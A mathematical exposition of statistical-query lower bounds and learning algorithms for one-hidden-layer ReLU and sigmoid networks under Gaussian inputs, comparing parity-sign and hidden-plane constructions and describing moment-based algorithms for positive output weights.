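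This argument works for every distribution that sign flips leave unchanged, including the uniform distributions on a sphere centred at 0 and on the cube [−1, 1]^d. It does not use the Gaussian density, the independence of the coordinates or the shape of σ. On strings of ±1, g_S is a multiple of the parity on S. Goel and colleagues remark that any family with the same sign-flip identity is also orthogonal. Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024) used this in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* for networks whose output stays the same under certain rearrangements of the inputs, such as convolutional networks. They made the networks symmetric by averaging them over rearranged inputs in a way that preserves the sign-flip structure.

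The same flip shows that, for any k, a correlational query that ignores even one coordinate of S has exactly zero correlation with g_S. The earlier table of four examples showed this for two coordinates. If k = 10 and a query depends on only nine of the ten relevant coordinates, its correct answer is still 0.

### Two relevant coordinates

For k = 2 and ReLU units, the network adds up four terms. Because ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) = |t|, they combine into

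g(x) = (|x_1 + x_2| − |x_1 − x_2|)/√2 = √2 · sign(x_1 x_2) · min(|x_1|, |x_2|).

If x_1 and x_2 have the same sign, the first absolute value is the sum of their sizes and the second is the difference, which leaves twice the smaller size. If the signs differ, the two absolute values trade places. The network is thus a parity of two signs multiplied by a continuous factor that falls to zero wherever the parity would jump. At x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0.5 it equals about 0.71. (The four-unit network in the earlier table of four examples is this function divided by √2.)

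Its squared norm is twice the average of min(|x_1|, |x_2|)², and

min(|x_1|, |x_2|)² = (x_1² + x_2² − |x_1² − x_2²|)/2.

The first two squares each have average 1. The difference x_1² − x_2² equals 2uv, where u = (x_1 + x_2)/√2 and v = (x_1 − x_2)/√2 are independent standard normal variables. Since |u| and |v| each have average √(2/π), the average of |x_1² − x_2²| is 4/π. The squared norm of g is therefore 2 − 4/π, or about 0.73.

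### Which Hermite degrees survive

Because so many terms cancel, the proof also has to show that the networks are not close to zero. Write c_i for the Hermite coefficient of σ of degree i. Two hidden units with sign vectors v and w have correlation v·w/k between their weighted sums, so the rule for products of Hermite polynomials gives

‖g_S‖² = Σ_{v,w} χ(v)χ(w) Σ_i c_i² (v·w/k)^i.

Each term depends only on the vector u = v∘w, and every u arises from 2^k pairs. Hence

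‖g_S‖² = 2^k Σ_i (c_i²/k^i) Σ_u χ(u)(u_1 + … + u_k)^i.

Multiplying out the power gives one term for each list of i coordinates, with repetitions allowed. After multiplication by χ(u) = u_1 u_2 … u_k, the sum over all sign vectors u is 2^k if every coordinate appears in the list an odd number of times, and 0 otherwise. If M(i, k) is the number of lists of length i with this property, then

‖g_S‖² = 4^k Σ_i c_i² M(i, k)/k^i.

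If each of the k coordinates appears an odd number of times in a list, the list's length is a sum of k positive odd numbers, so it is at least k and has the same parity as k. The parity signs cancel all other lists, so degree i contributes only if i is at least k and i − k is even.

As a check, when k = 2, M(i, 2) = 2^(i−1) for every even i ≥ 2, so each of these degrees contributes 8c_i². The squared coefficients of the ReLU sum to 1/2. Removing degrees 0 and 1 leaves 1/2 − 1/(2π) − 1/4, and multiplying by 8 again gives 2 − 4/π.

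The formula also explains why the usable values of k depend on the activation, since beyond the lowest degrees every other coefficient of the ReLU and the sigmoid is zero. *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (2026) attributes such zeros to the symmetry of the activation. The ReLU is the sum of a linear and an even function, t/2 + |t|/2, and the sigmoid is an odd function plus the constant 1/2. With ReLU units and k = 3, the network g_S is zero for every input, so the construction needs even k for the ReLU, and it needs odd k for the sigmoid. The hard networks have no constant inside their units. Adding one would remove this restriction, because a shifted activation such as tanh(t + 0.5) has nonzero coefficients of both even and odd degree.

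The construction fails for polynomial activations of degree less than k, because g_S is then identically zero. For example, σ(t) = t² gives g_S(x) = 4x_1 x_2 when k = 2, but zero when k = 3.

### How large the norm is

All terms in the formula are non-negative, so any single term is a lower bound. Goel and colleagues keep the term of degree k. A list of length k in which every coordinate appears is just an ordering of the k coordinates, so M(k, k) = k! and

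‖g_S‖² ≥ 4^k c_k² k!/k^k.

By Stirling's approximation, k!/k^k is slightly larger than e^(−k), so the right-hand side is at least (4/e)^k c_k², where 4/e ≈ 1.47. The norm therefore grows exponentially with k unless c_k shrinks exponentially at a comparable rate.

For the ReLU it does not. *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (2021) lists the coefficients of |t|, and those of the ReLU at even degrees are half as large. For even k ≥ 4 this gives

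c_k² = [1·3·5·…·(k − 3)]²/(2π·k!),

which is 0.0066 for k = 4 and 0.0005 for k = 10. These numbers shrink only like k^(−2.5).

The sigmoid takes more work. Its nonzero coefficients are large enough, because (4/e)^k grows much faster than e^(−√k) shrinks. But the theorem from complex analysis that Goel and colleagues use to estimate them does not rule out that some odd coefficients are zero. Infinitely many of the odd coefficients must be nonzero, since the sigmoid is not a polynomial, and the proof uses only those values of k. Numerical evidence strongly suggests that every odd k would work, but an infinite sequence of hard cases is enough to rule out a polynomial bound for all d.

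*Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (2020) derives similar rates to determine how well polynomials approximate the two activations. For that, it is enough that the sigmoid's coefficients are small, whereas the lower bound on the norm requires that some of them are not too small.

Many other activations also work. Goel and colleagues point out that even a very weak lower bound on the norm would give a superpolynomial lower bound on queries. If the norm were only known to exceed 1/e^(e^(c·k)), one could take k of order log log d, which keeps the norm above an inverse power of d and still gives a bound of about d^(c·log log d) queries.

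### Scaling the output

The members of the family do not have norm 1, so the count of excluded targets needs a small adjustment. Zhao gives the appropriate form of Bessel's inequality. For orthogonal targets g_1, …, g_N and a query q of norm at most 1,

Σ ⟨q, g_i⟩²/‖g_i‖² ≤ 1.

Parity-sign networks with the same k differ only in which coordinates they use, so they have the same norm under Gaussian inputs. An answer of 0 at tolerance τ therefore rules out fewer than ‖g_S‖²/τ² of them, and the learner needs more than (N − 1)τ²/‖g_S‖² queries. The following figures are for ReLU units, d = 1,000 and τ = 0.001, with the norm summed over all degrees.

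| k | Hidden units | Networks in the family | Squared norm | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 499,500 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.1 × 10^10 | 0.30 | 1.4 × 10^5 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 0.43 | 3.2 × 10^9 |
| 8 | 256 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 0.87 | 2.8 × 10^13 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 2.12 | 1.2 × 10^17 |

Goel and colleagues bound the squared norm by 1, which is correct if ψ keeps the output between −1 and 1. For the plain sum, the bound fails at k = 10, where the squared norm is 2.12, and the excess grows exponentially for larger k. Each hidden unit has norm below 1, so the norm of a sum of m units is below m. To correct for this, one can either divide all output weights by m, which brings the norm below 1, or keep the weights and allow for a factor of m² in the number of queries.

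With a squashing function ψ, the difficulty is at the other end. A large norm of g_S could come from rare, enormous values, which ψ would flatten. Goel and colleagues therefore show that |g_S| reaches 1 often enough. For sigmoid units |g_S| is at most 2^k, so

‖g_S‖² ≤ 1 + 4^k · P(|g_S| ≥ 1).

Since the left-hand side is at least about (4/e)^k, the probability is at least e^(−k), up to smaller factors. ReLU units are unbounded, so the proof first caps each unit at a level proportional to k, which Gaussian inputs exceed too rarely to matter. Whenever |g_S| ≥ 1, the squashed output has absolute value at least ψ(1). The norm of f_S is therefore at least e^(−c·k) for some constant c.

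### The bound on queries

The theorem now follows from the size of the family. There are at least (d/k)^k ways to choose k coordinates out of d, so N is at least d^(k/2) whenever k ≤ √d. Set the tolerance to τ = N^(−1/4), which is smaller than any fixed inverse power of d once k grows. For the plain sum, the minimum number of queries is then about

Nτ²/m² = √N/m² ≥ d^(k/4)/4^k.

For large d, the factor 4^k is negligible compared with d^(k/4). Since k = log₂ m, the learner needs d^(c·log m) queries, for some constant c > 0, unless it uses queries with a tolerance of about d^(−c·log m) or smaller.

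If k is about log₂ d, the network has about d hidden units, which is polynomial in d, and the bound becomes d^(c·log d). The last row of the table is nearly this case, with 1,000 inputs and 1,024 hidden units.

The theorem's error bound depends on the scale of the output. A learner that makes too few queries has squared error at least ‖g_S‖²/2 on some target. For k = 10 and output weights of ±1, this bound is 1.06, while always answering 0 gives a squared error of 2.12. With output weights of ±1/1,024, always answering 0 gives a squared error of only two millionths, but the problem is equally hard relative to the variance of the target.

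The theorem of Goel and colleagues also covers squashed outputs, whose norm may be as small as e^(−c·k). It applies to learners that output a hypothesis with values between −1 and 1 and an inner product with the target of at least e^(−c·k). For a network of polynomial size, this threshold is an inverse power of d. The theorem therefore does not show that every such target, once squashed, is hard to learn to within a fixed error such as 0.01.

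The weights of these networks are also very special, since all 2^k weight vectors lie in a k-dimensional space and for every vector w the network also contains −w. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) includes this result among several that do not hold when the weights are non-degenerate or are changed slightly at random. The construction also needs many hidden units. Each additional relevant coordinate multiplies the number of candidate targets by roughly d/k but doubles the width of the network, so the exponent in the bound grows only like log m.

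## Nearly orthogonal networks hidden in random planes

Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid this doubling by placing all m = 2ℓ hidden units in a single plane. The learner does not know where the plane lies in d-dimensional space. The networks are only nearly orthogonal, but there are exponentially many of them, and the exponent in the resulting bound grows like m instead of log m.

### Alternating signs around a circle

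Start with just two inputs, z_1 and z_2. Place 2ℓ weight vectors of length 1 around the circle at equal angles of π/ℓ, and let their output weights alternate between −1 and +1:

F(z) = Σ (−1)^j σ(z_1 cos(πj/ℓ) + z_2 sin(πj/ℓ)), summed over j = 1, …, 2ℓ.

Rotating the input by π/ℓ has the same effect as moving every weight vector to its neighbour's position. Neighbours have opposite output weights, so the rotation turns F into −F. Applying an odd function such as tanh to the output preserves this property.

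Polynomials of low degree cannot alternate this quickly. On a circle of radius r around 0, a polynomial of degree n is a sum of waves cos(qθ) and sin(qθ), where θ is the angle and q is at most n. For example, z_1² − z_2² equals r² cos(2θ). F is also a sum of such waves, and it changes sign when θ shifts by π/ℓ. A wave does this only if q is an odd multiple of ℓ, so F contains only the frequencies ℓ, 3ℓ, 5ℓ and so on. The product of two waves of different frequencies averages to zero over the circle, and the Gaussian density is constant on each circle, so F has zero correlation with every polynomial of degree below ℓ.

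### Four ReLU units

For ℓ = 2, the weight vectors point along the two axes in both directions, and with ReLU units the network is

F(z) = ReLU(z_1) + ReLU(−z_1) − ReLU(z_2) − ReLU(−z_2) = |z_1| − |z_2|.

Its mean is zero, and so are its correlations with z_1 and z_2. But it does correlate with a polynomial of degree 2. Since E|z_1| = √(2/π) and E|z_1|³ = 2√(2/π),

E[(|z_1| − |z_2|)(z_1² − z_2²)] = 2(E|z_1|³ − E|z_1|) = 2√(2/π) ≈ 1.60.

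The cancellation thus covers all degrees below ℓ but not ℓ itself. Diakonikolas and colleagues correctly state in their introduction that the first ℓ − 1 moments vanish, but one of their lemmas also includes degree ℓ. The slip changes an exponent in the proof from ℓ to ℓ + 1 and does not affect the theorem.

Rotated by 45°, |z_1| − |z_2| is also the parity-sign network with k = 2, (|x_1 + x_2| − |x_1 − x_2|)/√2. Larger networks of the two kinds differ. With 16 hidden units, the parity signs cancel all terms of degree below 4, while the alternating signs cancel all terms of degree below 8.

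### Even and odd ℓ

The activation again restricts the usable sizes. Opposite weight vectors are ℓ steps apart on the circle, so they have opposite output weights when ℓ is odd. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, each opposite pair of ReLU units then sums to a linear function, and the whole network is linear. For odd ℓ ≥ 3, the network must also have zero correlation with every linear function, so it is zero everywhere. Sigmoid networks vanish when ℓ is even, because opposite units then have equal output weights, σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, and the resulting constants cancel across pairs. Diakonikolas and colleagues give the general rule that the network vanishes exactly when the part of σ with the same parity as ℓ (its even or odd part) is a polynomial of degree below ℓ.

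The rule for products of Hermite polynomials also gives the norm:

‖F‖² = Σ_i c_i² · 2ℓ Σ_t (−1)^t cos^i(πt/ℓ), with t running from 0 to 2ℓ − 1.

*Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* evaluates the inner sum for even ℓ. It is zero for i below ℓ and for odd i, and positive for every even i from ℓ on, which confirms the exact degree. At i = ℓ, the factor multiplying c_ℓ² is 8ℓ²/2^ℓ. For ReLU units, expanding |cos θ| into waves gives the total in closed form:

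‖F‖² = (16ℓ²/π²) · [1/(ℓ² − 1)² + 1/(9ℓ² − 1)² + 1/(25ℓ² − 1)² + …].

| ℓ | Hidden units | Squared norm | Share of degree ℓ in the squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.73 | 88% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.12 | 45% |
| 6 | 12 | 0.048 | 19% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.017 | 2% |

The function's norm shrinks only like 1.28/ℓ, so output weights of about ±0.8ℓ restore it to 1. As ℓ grows, most of the function moves to degrees well above ℓ, where functions on different planes are even less correlated.

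### Placing the function in d dimensions

To build a target on d inputs, choose two perpendicular vectors u_1 and u_2 of length 1 and set

F_U(x) = F(u_1·x, u_2·x), divided by the norm of F.

This is still a one-hidden-layer network with 2ℓ units, whose unit-length hidden weight vectors lie in the plane U spanned by u_1 and u_2. For ℓ = 2 it is a multiple of |u_1·x| − |u_2·x|. Since u_1·x and u_2·x are independent standard normal variables, the network has the same norm for every choice of plane. A learner who knew the plane would have almost nothing left to find except the pattern's angle within it.

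Two random planes in ℝ^d are almost perpendicular when d is large. If u and v are random unit vectors in ℝ^d, the absolute value of their inner product is typically about 1/√d and exceeds t with probability at most 2e^(−dt²/2). The overlap ρ of two planes is the largest inner product between a unit vector in one and a unit vector in the other. Given an orthonormal basis for each plane, ρ is at most twice the largest absolute value of the four inner products between basis vectors of different planes, so it exceeds 2t with probability at most 8e^(−dt²/2).

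This probability is so small that a huge number of planes can all be nearly perpendicular to one another. Among N random planes there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, and if N is at most e^(dt²/4)/2, the expected number of pairs with overlap above 2t is less than 1. Some choice of N planes therefore has no such pair. With d = 1,000,000 and t = 0.02, one can choose about 1.3 × 10^43 planes whose overlaps are all at most 0.04. In their general statement, Diakonikolas and colleagues use about 2^(d^c) planes with overlaps of order d^(c − 1/2), for any constant c between 0 and 1/2.

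### How the overlap limits the correlation

For two planes U and V, we can choose the spanning vectors so that u_1·v_2 = u_2·v_1 = 0. The other two inner products, ρ_1 = u_1·v_1 and ρ_2 = u_2·v_2, are the cosines of the two angles between the planes, and the overlap ρ is the larger of their absolute values.

In the plane U, the products H_a(u_1·x)H_b(u_2·x) with a + b = i form an orthonormal basis for the polynomials that make up the degree-i part of a function. The corresponding products in V do the same there. By the rule for correlated Gaussian variables, two such products have correlation ρ_1^a ρ_2^b if they use the same a and b, and 0 otherwise. In absolute value this is at most ρ^i. The degree-i parts of F_U and F_V can therefore correlate by at most ρ^i times the squared norm of the degree-i part. Because all degrees below ℓ are missing and the total squared norm is 1,

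|⟨F_U, F_V⟩| ≤ ρ^ℓ.

For ℓ = 2, the correlation can be computed exactly and checked against the bound. If ρ_1 = ρ_2 = 0.1 and the patterns in the two planes line up, the correlation of the two normalized networks is 0.0088, just below the bound of 0.01. For ℓ = 10 and the same overlap, the bound is 10^(−10).

### The lower bound

All the ingredients for the counting argument are now in place. There are N targets of norm 1 with pairwise correlations of at most κ = ρ^ℓ. The formula for the statistical dimension, with γ = κ + 1/√N, gives a dimension of at least √N. A learner with tolerance √γ or coarser therefore needs on the order of √N queries. Since κ is roughly d^(−ℓ(1/2 − c)) and N is exponential in d^c, this yields the theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues. Any learner that makes only correlational queries and reaches a small constant squared error on every target needs one of the following,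 for suitable constants c > 0:

- at least 2^(d^c) queries, or
- at least one query with tolerance at most d^(−c·m) + 2^(−d^c).

The second term in the tolerance reflects the limited size of the family and matters only when m is about as large as a power of d. The "small constant" need not be very small, because the argument for orthogonal targets still gives a squared error of at least (1 − κ)/2 on some target, only slightly below the 1/2 for exact orthogonality.

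With a million inputs again and ℓ = 10, the network has 20 hidden units. Overlaps of at most 0.04 give κ ≈ 10^(−14). At tolerance 2 × 10^(−7), or about 2.5 × 10^13 examples per query, the learner needs at least 2 × 10^29 queries. For parity-sign networks with 16 hidden units, also scaled to norm 1, the lower bound at this tolerance is only 1.7 × 10^9 queries.

For more accurate queries, the parity-sign networks give the stronger bound. When the tolerance is below √κ, here about 10^(−7), the argument for this set of planes gives no bound, while the bound for the parity-sign networks decreases gradually and reaches a single query near 5 × 10^(−12). Choosing planes with smaller overlaps extends the first bound to smaller tolerances but allows fewer planes.

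Even for networks with a fixed number m of units, the number of queries is exponential when the tolerance is coarse enough. This does not imply that such networks are hard to learn, because a polynomial number of examples gives a tolerance finer than d^(−c·m). The bound becomes superpolynomial only when m grows with d, but m can grow arbitrarily slowly.

The exponent in the lower bound cannot improve by more than a constant factor when m is small relative to d. *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2023) gives an algorithm for ReLU networks with arbitrary output weights that needs (dm/ε)^(O(m)) examples and steps, where O(m) means at most a constant times m. This is d^(O(m)) when the error ε is fixed and m is at most a fixed power of d.

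### The origin in Gaussian mixtures

The idea of hiding a function in a random subspace comes from work on learning Gaussian mixtures, where the data have no labels. Each point in a Gaussian mixture is drawn from one of several normal distributions, chosen at random. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, studied how hard it is to learn such a mixture from its points. In their hard examples, the data follow a one-dimensional mixture along one hidden direction and the standard normal distribution in every perpendicular direction. The one-dimensional mixture has the same low-order moments as the standard normal distribution.

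A mixture of two components can already match the first three moments of the standard normal distribution. If the centres are +0.9 and −0.9 and both components have variance 0.19, the mixture has mean 0, variance 0.81 + 0.19 = 1 and third moment 0. Its fourth moment is 3 − 2 · 0.9⁴ ≈ 1.69 instead of 3. A learner that checks only the first three moments would find nothing unusual in any direction, although the points form two fairly distinct clusters. More components can match more moments, so the learner needs higher-degree polynomials to find the hidden direction. The complexity of statistical query learning therefore grows like a power of d whose exponent increases with the number of components, even though polynomially many examples contain enough information.

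For networks, the inputs are exactly Gaussian in every direction, and only the labels depend on the hidden subspace. Moment matching therefore requires the label to have zero correlation with every low-degree polynomial of the input. No nonzero network of ReLU units without bias terms can satisfy this with a single hidden direction. Along a direction t, every such network reduces to a·ReLU(t) + b·ReLU(−t). A zero mean requires a = −b and zero correlation with t requires a = b, so only the zero function remains. In a plane, the weight vectors can point in many more directions, and units with alternating signs can cancel these correlations up to a degree set by the number of units.

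### The two families compared

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the independent result is stronger for correlational queries. The table shows where the difference comes from. Each c is a positive constant, which may differ between entries.

| | Parity-sign family | Hidden-plane family |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | m = 2^k | m = 2ℓ |
| Unknown part of the target | k of the d coordinates | a plane in d dimensions |
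| Correlation between members | exactly 0 | at most ρ^ℓ, about d^(−c·m) |
| Symmetry behind the proof | flipping the sign of one coordinate | rotating the plane by π/ℓ |
| Lowest degree that can survive | k = log₂ m | ℓ = m/2 |
| Size of the family | d!/(k!(d − k)!), at most d^(log₂ m) | 2^(d^c) |
| Queries needed | d^(c·log m) | 2^(d^c) |
| Unless some tolerance is as fine as | d^(−c·log m) | d^(−c·m) + 2^(−d^c) |
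| Error level in the theorem | an inner product of e^(−c·k) with the target is already hard to reach | a small constant squared error, for targets of norm 1 |

The hidden-plane construction cancels the low degrees with far fewer units than the parity-sign construction. Removing all degrees below 10 takes 20 units instead of 1,024. For networks whose width is a small power of d, the hidden-plane lower bound is exponential in a power of d, while the parity-sign bound is quasipolynomial.

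The orthogonality proof for the parity-sign family is simpler than the one for random planes. It needs only sign-flip symmetry, while the random-plane bound relies on how the Hermite parts of a function behave under the Gaussian. The parity-sign targets also remain hard for a learner who knows that only k coordinates matter, whereas a hidden-plane target generally depends on all d coordinates.

The error levels differ mostly because of scaling, since without a squashing function one can also scale the parity-sign networks to norm 1. With a squashing function, one cannot scale the output afterwards if the labels are to be +1 or −1 with the given average, so the norm of the squashed network matters for both families. For the hidden-plane networks with output weights ±1/m and tanh at the output, *Functional Gradients* proves a norm of at least order 1/m^6 for ReLU units and e^(−c√m) for sigmoid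 units.

Both constructions depend on negative output weights. ReLU networks with only positive output weights are much easier to learn. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns them with only polynomially many examples and arithmetic steps.

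## Why the signs of the output weights decide the difficulty

In both hard families, half of the hidden units have positive output weights and half have negative ones. For ReLU networks this mixture of signs is essential, and one matrix of simple averages shows why. Its entry in row r and column s is the correlation of the label with x_r x_s, or with x_r² − 1 when r = s. In matrix notation, with I for the identity matrix,

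A = E[y(xxᵀ − I)] = c Σ a_i w_i w_iᵀ,

where the hidden weight vectors w_i have length 1 and c = E[σ(t)(t² − 1)] for a standard normal t. For the ReLU, c = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

For any unit vector u, the number uᵀAu is the correlation of the label with (u·x)² − 1, and it equals c Σ a_i (w_i·u)². If every a_i is positive, no term is negative, so the sum is zero only when u is perpendicular to all the hidden weight vectors. The eigenvectors of A with nonzero eigenvalues therefore span the same space as the hidden weight vectors, and a learner can find this space by estimating A from data.

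Negative output weights allow the terms to cancel. In the hidden-plane network with ℓ = 4, the eight weight vectors are spaced 45° apart. The four on the axes have output weight +1, and the four on the diagonals have −1. For any two perpendicular unit vectors in a plane, the matrices wwᵀ sum to the plane's identity matrix. The axis vectors therefore contribute twice the identity, the diagonal vectors subtract the same amount, and A is zero. Either set of four units would be easy to learn from its own labels, but the learner sees only the difference between the two sets' outputs.

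For ℓ = 2, the network is |z_1| − |z_2|, and A has nonzero eigenvalues 0.80 and −0.80, whose eigenvectors span the plane the network depends on. For every larger ℓ, A is zero, as it is for parity-sign networks with more than two relevant coordinates.

Requiring positive output weights does not remove the difficulty for sigmoid networks. Since σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), changing a unit's output weight from −1 to +1 and negating its weight vector only adds 1 to the network's output. The hard-to-learn sigmoid networks of 2020 therefore differ from networks with positive output weights only by a known constant, and the lower bounds apply to these positive networks too. The matrix A does not help either, because c = 0 for the sigmoid. The algorithms below for positive weights need an activation with suitable Hermite coefficients of even degree, such as the ReLU.

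### Positive weights before 2026

Diakonikolas and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm in the same 2020 paper that introduced the hidden planes. Earlier algorithms for positive output weights required linearly independent weight vectors and slowed down as the vectors came closer to being dependent. Without such conditions, learning a network with even three hidden units had been an open problem.

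The algorithm estimates A and keeps the m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which span a space V. Suppose the estimate is accurate to within η in every direction, and let r be the part of w_i that lies outside V. Since A has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, rᵀAr is at most 2η|r|². Positivity gives a bound in the other direction:

rᵀAr = c Σ a_j (w_j·r)² ≥ c a_i (w_i·r)² = c a_i |r|⁴.

Together these give a_i|r|² ≤ 2η/c, or about 5η for the ReLU. With η = 0.001, a unit with output weight 0.1 has |r|² ≤ 0.05. So every unit either lies close to V or contributes little to the output. The inequality drops all terms but one, which is valid only because the dropped terms cannot be negative.

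The algorithm solves the remaining m-dimensional problem by trying a grid of candidate networks and keeping the one with the smallest error on fresh examples. Each candidate has m vectors in m dimensions, or m² coordinates, so the search takes (m/ε)^(O(m²)) steps. With ten values per coordinate and m = 10, the grid would have 10^100 points. The total time is polynomial in d only if m is at most about √(log d).

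*Small Covers for Near-Zero Sets of Polynomials and Learning Latent Variable Models* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) uses higher moments to make the search much smaller. A learner can estimate Σ a_i q(w_i), for a polynomial q of even degree, from correlations of the label with Hermite polynomials. If q is the square of a polynomial p and the output weights a_i are positive, the sum is zero only if p vanishes at every hidden weight vector w_i.

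Linear polynomials p give the same information as A, but quadratic ones give more. In ten dimensions there are 55 independent quadratic forms. Requiring a form to be zero at ten given vectors imposes only ten conditions, so at least 45 independent forms are zero at all of them. The hidden weight vectors must lie where all these polynomials are nearly zero, and the paper proves that fairly few small balls cover this region. With polynomials of degree about log m, the running time is a polynomial in d, m and 1/ε plus (m/ε)^(O(log² m)), which is quasipolynomial in m.

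High moments take a lot of space to write down. The moment of order n is the tensor Σ a_i w_i^(⊗n), an array of d^n numbers, each a weighted sum of products of n coordinates of the w_i. For d = 1,000 and n = 10, it has 10^30 entries. *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2024) gives a way to compute with a compressed description instead.

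Zheng's version of this compression works one order at a time. The m tensors w_i^(⊗n) span at most m dimensions, however large n is. Given m basis tensors of order n − 1, the learner combines each of them with each of the d coordinates to get md candidates of order n. It then estimates the matrix of moments between these candidates and keeps its m leading eigenvectors. With m = 20 and d = 1,000, the learner never handles more than 20,000 candidates at a time. Positivity makes it safe to discard the other directions, for the same reason as with A.

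The 2024 algorithm approximates the whole target by its Hermite parts up to degree n. Even with compression, the time needed to estimate these parts includes a factor of 2^(O(n)). The squares of the ReLU's Hermite coefficients beyond degree n add up to about n^(−1.5), so an error of norm ε requires n to be about ε^(−4/3), or 460 for ε = 0.01. The running time is polynomial in d and m but exponential in a power of 1/ε. For very small errors, the quasipolynomial algorithm of 2020 is faster.

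### Time polynomial in d, m and 1/ε

For positive weights, two papers from October 2026 give algorithms that run in time polynomial in all three quantities: Zheng's and *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026). Both use compressed high-order moments only to find the hidden directions roughly. The second paper uses moments of order n of about log(m/ε), so a factor of 2^(O(n)) is still polynomial. The learner then refines the directions step by step.

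The method of Diakonikolas and colleagues begins by removing the linear part of the target. Since ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, the vector g = E[yx] equals ½ Σ a_i w_i, and

y − g·x = ½ Σ a_i |w_i·x|.

Replacing w_i with −w_i does not change the remaining function, so it is enough to find each direction up to sign. Units with output weights far below ε/m contribute too little to matter.

Next, the learner takes the moment tensor of order 2p + 2 and contracts it with a vector u in all but two of its positions. Up to a known factor, this leaves the matrix

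Σ a_i (w_i·u)^(2p) w_i w_iᵀ,

which is A with a new weight on each unit. High powers exaggerate small differences. If three units with equal output weights have inner products 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with u, the first has 33% of the total weight at p = 0, 64% at p = 1 and 98% at p = 5. The leading eigenvector is then close to w_1. Units that point in almost the same direction as w_1 do no harm, because their contributions reinforce it. A random u favours any given unit with a probability that is at least an inverse polynomial, so polynomially many draws produce a good candidate for every unit that matters.

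With real random vectors u, however, the signal is too weak compared with the estimation error. For a random unit vector in m dimensions, w_i·u is typically about 1/√m, so its 2p-th power is about m^(−p). For m = 100 and p = 10, that is 10^(−20). Drawing u from a Gaussian makes w_i·u larger but also magnifies the errors in the tensor. For example, an order-4 tensor can have an error of the form I ⊗ I. Contracting this error with u twice gives (u·u)I, and u·u is about 1,000 for a real Gaussian u in 1,000 dimensions.

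The solution is to use a complex vector u = b + ib′, where b and b′ are independent real Gaussian vectors. Then

u·u = |b|² − |b′|² + 2i(b·b′).

The two large squares nearly cancel, so the typical size of u·u falls to √(8d), or about 89. The inner products w_i·u do not shrink, so the error drops relative to the signal. This advantage also holds at higher orders.

This stage produces a polynomially long list of vectors. For every unit that matters, the list contains a vector whose inner product with w_i is at least 0.99 in absolute value, so it lies within about 8° of w_i or −w_i. The list may also contain many useless vectors.

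To refine a candidate v, the learner must find which way to turn it. It keeps each example with probability exp(−(γ^(−2) − 1)(v·x)²/2), for a small number γ, which favors inputs with v·x close to 0. This keeps a fraction γ of the examples. The learner then stretches the remaining inputs by 1/γ along v, which makes them standard normal again. The labels still come from a positive ReLU network, but the component of each hidden weight vector along v shrinks by a factor of γ.

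Suppose v is 8° away from w_i. With γ = 0.01, the component of w_i along v shrinks from 0.99 to 0.0099, while the perpendicular component stays at 0.14, so the hidden vector in the new data is about 86° from v. Repeating the rough search on these data finds the direction in which v should turn, up to sign, so the learner takes a small step each way and keeps both results. A few such steps reduce the angle by a constant factor, so about log(m/ε) rounds are enough.

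Each round produces many new candidates, most of them useless. To test a candidate v, the learner computes

E[y H_n(v·x)]/c_n = Σ a_i cos^n θ_i,

where n is even and θ_i is the angle between v and w_i. At degree n = 1,000, a unit at 0.1 radians contributes 0.0067 times its output weight, while one at 0.2 radians contributes only 2 × 10^(−9) times its weight. A small total therefore means that no important unit is near v. With mixed signs it could also mean that two nearby units cancel.

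Several surviving candidates may be close to the same hidden vector, so the learner keeps a candidate only if it is far enough from those already kept. This pruning leaves at most m vectors, which keeps the list from growing from round to round. At the end, the learner fits a non-negative coefficient to each term |v_j·x| by solving a convex least-squares problem.

The resulting hypothesis is a linear function plus at most m absolute values. Zheng's algorithm returns a ReLU network with positive output weights and at most m + min(m, d) hidden units. It also tolerates label noise whose variance depends on the input. For arbitrary labels, Zheng proves only that the squared error, apart from unavoidable noise and the chosen ε, is at most about m³ times that of the best positive network with m units, up to logarithmic factors.

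### Mixed signs and a fixed number of units

With mixed signs, even the scale of the target is harder to determine. A positive ReLU network whose output weights add up to b has mean b/√(2π), so the average label gives the scale directly. By contrast, Diakonikolas and Kane consider the network

ReLU(u·x) + ReLU(v·x) − ReLU((u + v)·x),

which is zero unless u·x and v·x have opposite signs. If the angle between u and v is 0.001 radians, this happens for about one input in 3,100, and with smaller angles it can be as rare as one likes. No fixed number of examples can then guarantee a small error relative to the norm of the target. Results for mixed signs therefore limit Σ|a_i| and measure the error on an absolute scale.

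Chen, Dou and colleagues (2023) gave the first algorithm for mixed signs that runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε for every fixed m, in *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*. Like the method for positive weights, it contracts moment tensors with a random vector to produce matrices. On the hidden-plane networks, these matrices are all zero up to an order proportional to m, but the proof shows that orders up to a somewhat larger multiple of m always contain enough information.

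The main difficulty is that some weight vectors may be almost equal, and separating them would require extremely precise moment estimates. The algorithm treats sufficiently close units as one, learns some of the units, subtracts them from the target and repeats. The errors grow so much from one round to the next that the running time is (d/ε) to the power m^(O(log² m)).

In *A faster and simpler algorithm for learning shallow networks*, Chen and Narayanan (2023) showed that the first round is enough. They construct a polynomial that equals 1 on one cluster of units and 0 on the others, so the corresponding combination of moments isolates that cluster. The polynomial has degree at most m², and the exponent in the running time falls to O(m²).

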